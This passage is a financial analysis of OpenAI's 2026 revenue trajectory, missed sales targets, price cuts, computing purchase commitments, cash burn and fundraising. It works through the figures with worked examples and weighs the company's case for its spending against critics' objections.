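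The argument also holds only if revenue follows the total number of users, and in early 2026 it mostly didn't. Subscribers rose 17% during the first quarter, from 47 million to 55 million, while total users barely changed. Businesses also pay OpenAI for API access, and that revenue doesn't depend on how many people use ChatGPT.

OpenAI was 95 million users short of one billion. If 6% of those missing users had subscribed at $20 a month, in line with existing users, they would have added roughly $340 million, or 6%, to the quarter's revenue. The true loss was probably smaller, because people who come to ChatGPT late are presumably less keen to pay for it.

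User numbers still matter in the longer run, since free users see advertisements and are the most likely to subscribe later. By the third quarter ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million subscribers, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*. Since the first quarter, users had risen by a third, subscribers by more than 80% and revenue by 75%. The sceptics were wrong to expect user numbers to stay flat, and revenue would probably have risen less if user numbers had done so.

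### Missed sales targets

Better evidence of a slowdown came from inside OpenAI. On 27 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had missed several monthly sales targets in 2026, after Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) adds that subscriber cancellations remained a problem. The Decoder describes the miss as falling short of an internal revenue target for the first quarter.

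The day after the Journal's report, Oracle's shares fell about 5%, CoreWeave's 7% and SoftBank's nearly 10%, according to *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster* (Roytburg, 2026). Munster, whose investment firm owns OpenAI shares, thought the story was true but people were reading too much into it. He pointed out that the Journal had not made clear whether OpenAI had missed its ordinary projections or more ambitious "stretch" targets, or by how much.

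This is a good objection, even from someone with money at stake. Companies often set sales targets that they expect to miss some of the time, because easy targets do little to motivate staff. OpenAI's internal targets may also have added up to more than $30 billion, which would explain how it could miss monthly targets in the spring and still be on pace in May for its $30 billion goal.

Munster also argued that Codex could keep revenue doubling every year. That was cautious for a company whose revenue had just tripled, but it was close to the next quarter's growth of 18%, which would roughly double revenue in a year if it continued.

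### A slow second quarter

OpenAI's revenue rose to $6.7 billion in the second quarter. That disappointed some shareholders, and the company grew more slowly from the previous quarter than the software firm Palantir, the memory-chip maker Micron or CoreWeave, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*. SiliconANGLE wrote that ChatGPT's growth had stalled while Anthropic's coding tool was a huge success with businesses.

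The sceptics were partly right, because revenue was growing much more slowly than in 2025. But it still rose by $1 billion in three months, slightly more than in the first quarter. Competition for business customers explains the slowdown better than the number of people using ChatGPT. According to The Next Web, corporate customers had become cautious about spending and were moving some tasks to cheaper Chinese models.

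Annualised figures had pointed to a stronger quarter. In May, Digital Today reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had recently passed $30 billion. The Decoder gave a similar figure, and probably hadn't confused it with the $30 billion goal for the year, because Digital Today listed the two separately. But $6.7 billion a quarter is only $26.8 billion a year.

One possible explanation is that someone annualised an unusually good week. GMT8 Press' *OpenAI's annual revenue exceeds 25 billion dollars, Anthropic closing the gap* (2026) reported in March that annualising the best recent week would have given about $30 billion, compared with $25 billion for the four-week figure. Journal reporter Berber Jin wrote that the newspaper had looked into the quarterly results because OpenAI had been "tossing out a lot of vague ARR numbers".

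### Why revenue jumped in the third quarter

Revenue then rose 49% in one quarter, to $10 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed the rebound to demand for newer models and business products. Dina reports that Bloomberg credited new models, aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents.

The improvement began in July, when OpenAI launched a new set of models. Annualised revenue rose 20% from June to July, and annualised business revenue rose 32%, according to Wallstreetcn. Around the same time, OpenAI released a "super app" that combined ChatGPT, Codex and a web browser, and cut the prices of two of its latest models. Because these changes came within weeks of each other, it isn't possible to tell from the revenue figures how much each contributed.

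According to 杨, Friar said on 10 November that consumer sales had risen 20% in the quarter and business sales had doubled to half of revenue. On those figures, businesses accounted for about $2.5 billion of the increase and consumers for about $0.8 billion.

These figures don't quite match OpenAI's earlier statements. If business sales doubled to $5 billion, they were 37% of second-quarter revenue, but OpenAI said in March that they were above 40%. "Doubled" may compare annualised revenue at the start and end of the quarter, which is how OpenAI later described it to Fortune. Even if businesses supplied 45% of second-quarter revenue, they would still account for about 60% of the increase.

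Friar credited OpenAI's coding and cybersecurity products, as well as Dots, its platform for running agents inside companies. She also said a contract with Microsoft had held OpenAI back from selling through other cloud companies, and that she expected such sales to help in 2027.

### How a price cut can raise revenue

A price cut lowers revenue from existing use, so it raises total revenue only if usage grows enough to more than make up for the lower price. Suppose a software company pays an OpenAI agent to check changes to its code. At $10 a check, the company checks only the 100 riskiest changes each month and pays $1,000. At $4, checking 400 changes is worthwhile, and the company pays $1,600. OpenAI's revenue from the company rises 60% even though the price per check fell 60%.

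The price cut doesn't necessarily increase OpenAI's gross profit. If each check costs $3 in computing, gross profit falls from $700 to $400. It rises above $700 only if the cost per check falls below $2.25. Without a gross margin for the third quarter, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's actual price cuts increased its gross profit.

A price cut can also pay off by stopping customers from leaving. If the software company was about to move all its checks to a Chinese model, OpenAI could either cut its price and earn $1,600 from them or earn nothing. 金融界 reports that OpenAI cut prices to win business customers, and The Next Web's account suggests that it was also trying to keep existing ones.

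### The autumn plateau

Growth seems to have stopped after September. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That implies OpenAI had expected about $62 billion.

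The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester was very impressed by the model's ability to operate a computer, but he "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Landymore (2026) adds that customers had not increased their spending, in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

Reports suggest that GPT-6.2 came out in November. If so, it can't fully explain the plateau, because revenue could still have grown throughout October. Google's latest model came out in late November, too late to explain much of the plateau. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that it was becoming more diversified.

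Quarterly revenue can keep rising after annualised revenue levels off. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third, because its revenue was still climbing during the third. The plateau would become visible in the first quarter of 2027. If revenue stayed at $12.5 billion, it would be unchanged from the previous quarter but still 2.2 times the $5.7 billion of a year earlier.

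### Goals and forecasts

OpenAI's revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 was $22.4 billion, $7.6 billion short of its $30 billion goal. At $50 billion a year, making up the difference takes about eight weeks, so OpenAI probably reached the goal in late November. If that rate holds through December, revenue for 2026 will be about $35 billion, 2.7 times the 2025 total.

Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July, according to a count by the writer Benjamin Todd. He reviewed 18 months of predictions in October 2026 in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

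Todd's count matches other figures. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $28 billion at the start of July, and 20% growth would have taken it to about $34 billion. Anthropic announced $65 billion that month, for a total of $99 billion. Subtracting the cloud companies' share from Anthropic's figure would still leave a total of about $94 billion, so the difference in accounting methods doesn't explain the forecasters' error. OpenAI supplied only about a third of the total, and the surprise came mainly from Anthropic.

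Todd also found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is partly true of OpenAI, which missed internal targets in spring and autumn but probably beat its goal for the year.

### Revenue as evidence of AI progress

Rising revenue is some evidence that AI is becoming more capable or more useful. Customers who pay by the token can stop at any time, so if they keep buying more each month, they presumably think the product is worth the price. User numbers are weaker evidence because people can use ChatGPT for free.

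OpenAI's revenue also depends on how it is doing against its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $10.4 billion in the first quarter, $18.3 billion in the second and $27 billion in the third. Their combined revenue grew 75% in the second quarter, when OpenAI seemed to be struggling, and 48% in the third, when it rebounded. Using OpenAI's revenue to track demand for AI would have given the wrong direction in both quarters. The two companies count revenue differently, but the difference is far too small to explain the gap between OpenAI's 18% growth in the second quarter and the combined 75%.

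Prices also make it harder to infer AI progress from revenue. Chinese developers released cheap models that were good enough for many business tasks, which made AI more useful for the money but reduced OpenAI's sales and pushed it to cut prices. Progress can therefore lower a company's revenue, at least until customers find enough new uses to make up for the lower prices.

Marketing can raise revenue without any improvement in the product. By TechSpot's figures, OpenAI's sales and marketing costs rose more than fivefold in 2025, and went from 30 to 44 cents per dollar of revenue. Some of that spending may have gone to serving free users, but an increase this large should still have brought in more customers.

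Some customers are also only experimenting. If a company gives 1,000 programmers $100 a month each to try OpenAI's coding agent, OpenAI earns $300,000 in a quarter whether or not the agent writes anything useful. Revenue will reflect how well the agent worked only when the company decides whether to renew the budget, so a year of steady spending by the same customers is much better evidence of its usefulness than one quarter of rapid growth.

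Direct tests are a better guide to AI capability than revenue is. Todd had predicted that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. Over the same months, OpenAI's revenue slowed, jumped and then levelled off.

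## Computing commitments and whether revenue can pay for them

OpenAI has agreed to buy far more computing than its 2026 revenue could pay for. Its contracts with cloud companies came to an estimated $665 billion at the end of 2025 and run to 2030, according to the shareholder documents that 龙 summarises. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look* reports that the company's balance sheet nevertheless showed no debt and less than $750 million in lease liabilities on 31 March 2026. OpenAI spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment that quarter.

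Both descriptions can be true, because most of the $665 billion consists of purchase commitments, which are not debt.

### What a purchase commitment is

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something in future years. Suppose OpenAI signs a contract in January to rent $1 billion of computing a year for five years, starting in July. By the end of December it has used six months of computing and recorded $500 million in costs. If it hasn't yet paid for December, it owes the supplier $83 million, which appears on the balance sheet as a liability. The remaining $4.5 billion is a purchase commitment. It stays off the balance sheet because the supplier has not yet delivered that computing.

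If OpenAI borrowed $4.5 billion from a bank instead, the whole sum would be a liability from the first day, because OpenAI would already have the money. If it merely announced plans to build a $5 billion data centre with a partner, it would owe nothing.

Keeping purchase commitments off the balance sheet is normal accounting, and Augment notes that there is no suggestion OpenAI accounted for its contracts improperly. But this means the debt line leaves out nearly everything the company has promised to pay.

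### What the $665 billion contains

OpenAI rents nearly all the hardware it uses, according to Epoch AI. Its largest known contract is with Oracle, for $300 billion over five years, according to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*. It has also agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft and signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon, The Information reports. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar Compute Web Blurs the Lines Between Procurement and Investment* lists a CoreWeave contract worth up to $22.4 billion. These four contracts total about $610 billion, or 92% of the $665 billion.

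The match suggests that the $665 billion is mostly signed cloud contracts. But in February, The Decoder gave the same figure for the total cash OpenAI expected to pay out by 2030. One of the reports may have mislabelled the number, or OpenAI may have based its forecast on its contracts. If the $665 billion is a forecast, it includes some spending that OpenAI could still cancel without breaking a contract.

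The contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell how firm they are. 龙 writes that OpenAI must pay whether or not demand for AI grows as expected. That is probably right for capacity that suppliers deliver on time, but a customer normally owes nothing for an unfinished data centre. Suppliers may also prefer to renegotiate. Microsoft, for example, owns about 27% of OpenAI, so it would lose money on that stake if it pushed the company into bankruptcy over a bill.

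Announced plans are much less firm. In 2025 Nvidia said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but Augment puts Nvidia's reported investment at $30 billion by August 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East counts the $100 billion as an OpenAI spending commitment, although most of the money was supposed to go from Nvidia to OpenAI, at least at first. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz put OpenAI's total commitments at $1.15 trillion between 2025 and 2035, but $350 billion of that is an estimate for custom chips, based on a benchmark price of $35 billion per gigawatt of capacity.

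The totals in news reports differ mostly because they count different things over different periods.

| Reported | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $1.4 trillion over eight years | Signed contracts and announced plans |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion by 2030 | Spending target given to investors |
| June 2026 | $665 billion, to 2030 | Purchase commitments at the end of 2025 |
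| September 2026 | $856 billion, 2026 to 2030 | Forecast for computing and infrastructure, made in July |
| December 2026 | $750 billion, to 2030 | Computing commitments |

The $1.4 trillion figure appears in a letter to OpenAI from Senator Elizabeth Warren, among other places, and the lower target appears in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030*. The newest figure comes from *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) by Radar Digital, a minor outlet that may have used a broader definition. If it is comparable with the $665 billion, OpenAI's commitments grew by $85 billion, in addition to any new commitments that replaced the computing it used during the year.

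Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the rise from $600 billion to $856 billion may be partly a matter of definition, because the February target covered computing while the July forecast also covered infrastructure. But OpenAI had presented the February figure as a reduction from $1.4 trillion, and five months later it was planning to spend 43% more than that reduced figure.

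### How much revenue OpenAI would need

Spread evenly over five years, $665 billion is $133 billion a year. That is almost six times OpenAI's annualised first-quarter revenue ($22.8 billion) and 2.7 times its annualised revenue in September (about $50 billion).

OpenAI's computing bills will be lower than average now and higher later, because suppliers are still building much of the capacity. OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion and cash burn of $45 billion in 2026, so it will spend about $80 billion this year. Even if all of that went on computing under these contracts, $585 billion would be left to pay from 2027 to 2030, or about $146 billion a year.

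OpenAI already pays for most of its computing through such contracts, so adding these sums to its existing losses would count some costs twice. As the company uses the capacity, it records the spending as cost of revenue if the chips run its products for customers, and as research and development costs if they train models.

At its first-quarter gross margin of 39%, OpenAI would have needed $22 billion in revenue, nearly four times what it had, to cover the quarter's $8.6 billion of research and development. It would have needed even more to cover sales, marketing and administration as well.

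The requirement also changes as OpenAI grows. Its adjusted costs rose about 65% between the first and third quarters. If research costs rose by the same percentage, they reached $14.2 billion. The table shows the quarterly revenue needed to cover research alone.

| Gross margin | Research at $8.6 billion | Research at $14.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | $22 billion | $36 billion |
| 50% | $17 billion | $28 billion |
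| 60% | $14 billion | $24 billion |

If the margin had stayed the same, the target would have moved $14 billion further away in six months, while revenue rose by $4.3 billion. A higher margin helps a great deal, but even at 60%, OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion would have fallen well short of the target.

OpenAI plans to pay for its computing commitments by increasing revenue rapidly. The July presentation that Stan describes shows revenue reaching $350 billion in 2030, ten times the 2026 level, which requires average growth of 78% a year. The company forecasts $105 billion for 2027, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). If revenue then grew at a steady rate to $350 billion, the total from 2026 to 2030 would be about $880 billion. If revenue instead grew 50% a year from 2026, which would be excellent for almost any other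 company, the total would be about $460 billion.

The forecast of $105 billion in revenue for 2027 is demanding in itself. If annualised revenue is still $50 billion at the start of the year, it would have to grow about 11% every month, reaching $175 billion by December, to meet the forecast. OpenAI's revenue grew faster than that in the third quarter of 2026, but its annualised revenue hardly rose in October and November.

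The advertising forecast in OpenAI's long-term plan looks implausible. The Next Web reports that OpenAI expected advertising revenue to rise from $2.4 billion in 2026 to $102 billion in 2030. The advertising group WPP expects the whole market for advertising in AI search and chatbots, including Google's share, to total about $101 billion that year. OpenAI has probably already missed its 2026 forecast. Even if it had sold advertisements at August's rate from the February launch through August, and at the Cyber Monday rate for the rest of the year, it would have earned about $1.6 billion.

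### How long the money lasts

OpenAI had $73 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of March, up from $40 billion three months earlier. According to PYMNTS, The Information said OpenAI would not need to raise money soon if it kept using cash at the first-quarter pace of $3.7 billion a quarter. At that rate, the $73 billion would last almost five years.

Cash burn rose after the first quarter. In February, OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion in 2026, up from about $8 billion in 2025, and $57 billion in 2027, 金融界 reports. On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported a forecast of $45 billion for 2026, 80% higher than in February, and $40 billion for 2027. Subtracting the $3.7 billion burned in the first quarter leaves $41.3 billion for the last nine months of 2026, or nearly $14 billion a quarter.

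OpenAI's forecast for 2026 and 2027 combined rose only from $82 billion to $85 billion, although most headlines were about the increase for 2026. OpenAI now expects to spend the money sooner, and its lower figure for 2027 depends on revenue tripling.

OpenAI had received at most about $37 billion of March's $122 billion funding round by the end of that month, since its cash rose by $33 billion in the first quarter after it had burned $3.7 billion. Amazon promised $50 billion of the round, but $35 billion of that reportedly depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching "AGI" by the end of 2028, according to The Stack, a technology news site. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. That leaves roughly $50 billion that was not subject to Amazon's conditions but had not been paid by the end of March.

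In the autumn OpenAI began another funding round and received a first instalment of $11 billion. How long its money lasts depends on which of these sums one counts. The July presentation forecast that OpenAI would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027 leaves $193 billion for the last three years, or about $64 billion a year.

| Money counted | Left at the end of 2026 | Runs out |
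|---|---|---|
| $73 billion, with the older burn forecasts | $52 billion | November 2027 |
| $73 billion, with the December forecasts | $32 billion | October 2027 |
| The same, plus the $11 billion instalment | $43 billion | January 2028 |
| The same, plus the $50 billion from the March round | $93 billion | October 2028 |
| $130 billion in early December 2026 | $125 billion | Spring 2029 |

The last row uses the $130 billion that OpenAI had "on its balance sheet", according to a source familiar with its finances who spoke to Fortune, as Forlini reports. Adding the $50 billion and the $11 billion to $73 billion, then subtracting eight months of cash burn, gives about $97 billion. The difference of about $33 billion is close to Amazon's conditional $35 billion, so the source may have counted money that OpenAI has not received. The $130 billion could also be total assets, which include much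 besides cash.

On any of these counts, OpenAI has enough money for now, but it can't complete its plan with what it has raised. It started 2026 with $40 billion. Adding all of the $122 billion round and the $20 billion it is now seeking would bring that to $182 billion, $96 billion less than the forecast burn of $278 billion.

HSBC reached a similar result using a different method. In late 2025, the bank estimated that OpenAI would need another $207 billion by 2030 even if its revenue passed $200 billion, Fortune (2025) reported. Subtracting the two funding rounds since then leaves $65 billion still to raise.

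### Other people's balance sheets

OpenAI raised its forecast for computing in 2026 but lowered its forecast for cash burn between 2026 and 2030 from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. Stan attributes the drop to partners who finance much of the construction.

Partner financing gives OpenAI more time to pay for computing but raises the total cost. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion. If OpenAI builds it, its cash burn rises by $10 billion before the first chip is running. If a partner borrows the $10 billion and rents the building and chips to OpenAI for $2.6 billion a year, OpenAI's burn rises by only $2.6 billion in the first year. Over five years, however, OpenAI pays $13 billion, because the rent also has to cover the partner's interest and profit.

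The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025) reports that the investment group Blue Owl, the data centre company Crusoe and others were relying on OpenAI deals to service about $28 billion in loans, and that banks were discussing another $38 billion for Oracle and the data centre builder Vantage. A senior OpenAI executive described the strategy as "How does [OpenAI] leverage other people's balance sheets?"

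The arrangement also spreads the risk to OpenAI's partners, who still have to repay their lenders if OpenAI stops paying. Some suppliers are now taking on more of this risk to keep construction going. According to Augment, Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of up to $250 billion for a campus in Ohio that SoftBank's energy business would build and OpenAI would lease. Nvidia declined to comment, and the deal was not final in August.

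### OpenAI's case for spending

OpenAI justifies its computing plans with an argument that has three premises:

1. More computing produces better models.
2. Better models bring in more revenue.
3. The cost of each unit of service falls.

If all three hold, revenue should eventually outgrow the computing bill. Friar has argued that OpenAI's revenue rises along with its computing capacity. That is some support, but while added capacity could be raising revenue, the reverse is also possible, since a company with more customers has to rent more chips.

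The long-run link between more computing and better models is well supported, as the rapid rise in scores on mathematics and coding tests suggests. The main objection is that a bigger budget does not guarantee a better product. GPT-6.2 disappointed many early testers while OpenAI was spending more than ever. That release shows that OpenAI can spend a great deal on a model that customers don't want to pay more for, though one poor release doesn't refute a trend that has lasted years.

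Better models may not bring OpenAI more revenue, because rivals' models improve too. Google's new Neon model was gaining market share within days of its release in late November, Forlini reports, and Amazon had just released an open model called Ergo. If every company's models improve together, customers benefit but OpenAI may gain nothing. New models did help raise OpenAI's revenue by 49% in the third quarter. But better models have to keep bringing in more revenue every year until 2030, and annualised revenue has been flat since September.

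Anthropic's results support both sides. It had more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter and a much smaller operating loss, so a large computing budget is not the only way to attract customers. But Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in that quarter. A company that orders too little capacity in advance may have to buy more at short notice or turn customers away.

The cost of each unit of service has fallen. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the price of output at the level of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Blake adds that growth in use absorbed much of the saving. The Next Web wrote that inference gets more expensive to deliver as more people use it, which is true of the total bill but not of the cost per answer.

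A better objection is that competition can force OpenAI to pass the savings on to customers. If the cost of an answer falls from 6 cents to 3 and the price falls from 10 cents to 5, OpenAI's margin is still 40%, but its profit per answer falls from 4 cents to 2, so it has to sell twice as many answers to earn the same profit. OpenAI kept some of the savings in the first quarter, since its gross margin was 6 percentage points higher than a year earlier. The price cuts came later, and OpenAI's margins since then are unknown.

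OpenAI's argument tends to leave out the effect of long contracts. The cost of an answer depends on how much computing it needs and on the price of that computing. Better software reduces the amount needed, and OpenAI keeps the savings. But a fixed-price contract can prevent it from benefiting when the market price falls. Augment cites rental rates for Nvidia's H100 chip of nearly $8 an hour in early 2024 and about $1.70 in late 2025. A customer who had signed a contract for several years at the earlier rate would have been paying more than four times the market rate by late 2025. By March 2026, the market rate had risen to about $2.35.

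### The critics' case

The critics argue that OpenAI's losses grow with its business, so it depends on outside money that will run out before it becomes profitable.

The operating loss has grown in dollars but shrunk relative to revenue. OpenAI lost $2.37 for every dollar of revenue in 2024, $1.60 in 2025, $1.63 in the first quarter of 2026 and $1.35 in the third quarter. The loss therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed amount per sale, although the critics' argument sometimes implies that it is. The critics reply that a smaller loss per dollar of revenue doesn't help if total losses exceed what investors will provide, because OpenAI still has to pay its suppliers.

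Predictions that the money would run out have a poor record so far. In 2025 Gil Luria, an analyst at the financial firm D.A. Davidson, said OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments", as The Decoder reported. OpenAI then raised the largest private funding round in Silicon Valley's history. Luria was more careful in *OpenAI Needs A Trillion Dollars In The Next Four Years*, where he told Zitron that there was not enough capital to build everything OpenAI had promised, but enough to continue for at least a little while. Both of those claims are still consistent with the evidence.

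OpenAI has found it harder to raise money since the summer. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report. OpenAI has also given investors more time to commit. One financial adviser said that no wealthy client had shown interest and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting". Borrowing would also be expensive, Dina reports, because the major agencies have not rated OpenAI's credit.

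The planned IPO has also slipped. In June, when OpenAI filed confidentially, Dey cited a source who thought it might list as soon as September, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. OpenAI now aims for the first half of 2027, and two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to accept less than $1.25 trillion. The delay matters more because a listing would also release Amazon's $35 billion. But Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in its November IPO, so investors are still willing to put very large sums into AI companies.

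If funding dried up, OpenAI could cut spending by training fewer models, limiting free use of ChatGPT or delaying new data centres, though critics also tend to assume it can't. Purchase commitments make cuts harder, because OpenAI might have to pay for capacity it no longer wanted. It could try to rent that capacity to someone else, but funding would be most likely to dry up when demand for AI was weak and few companies would want to rent it.

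A valuation of $1.25 trillion means that some investors will buy a small part of OpenAI at that price, with $20 billion buying only about 1.6% of the company. It does not mean that investors think OpenAI is profitable or soon will be. They have also become more cautious about its sales, valuing the company at 25 times annualised revenue, compared with about 35 times in March.

The valuation determines how much of the company OpenAI has to sell to keep paying its suppliers. At $1.25 trillion, it could raise the missing $96 billion by selling new shares worth about 8% of that valuation. At half the valuation, it would have to sell about 15%. Investors would probably lower the price if OpenAI's growth disappointed them, which is also when it would need the money most.
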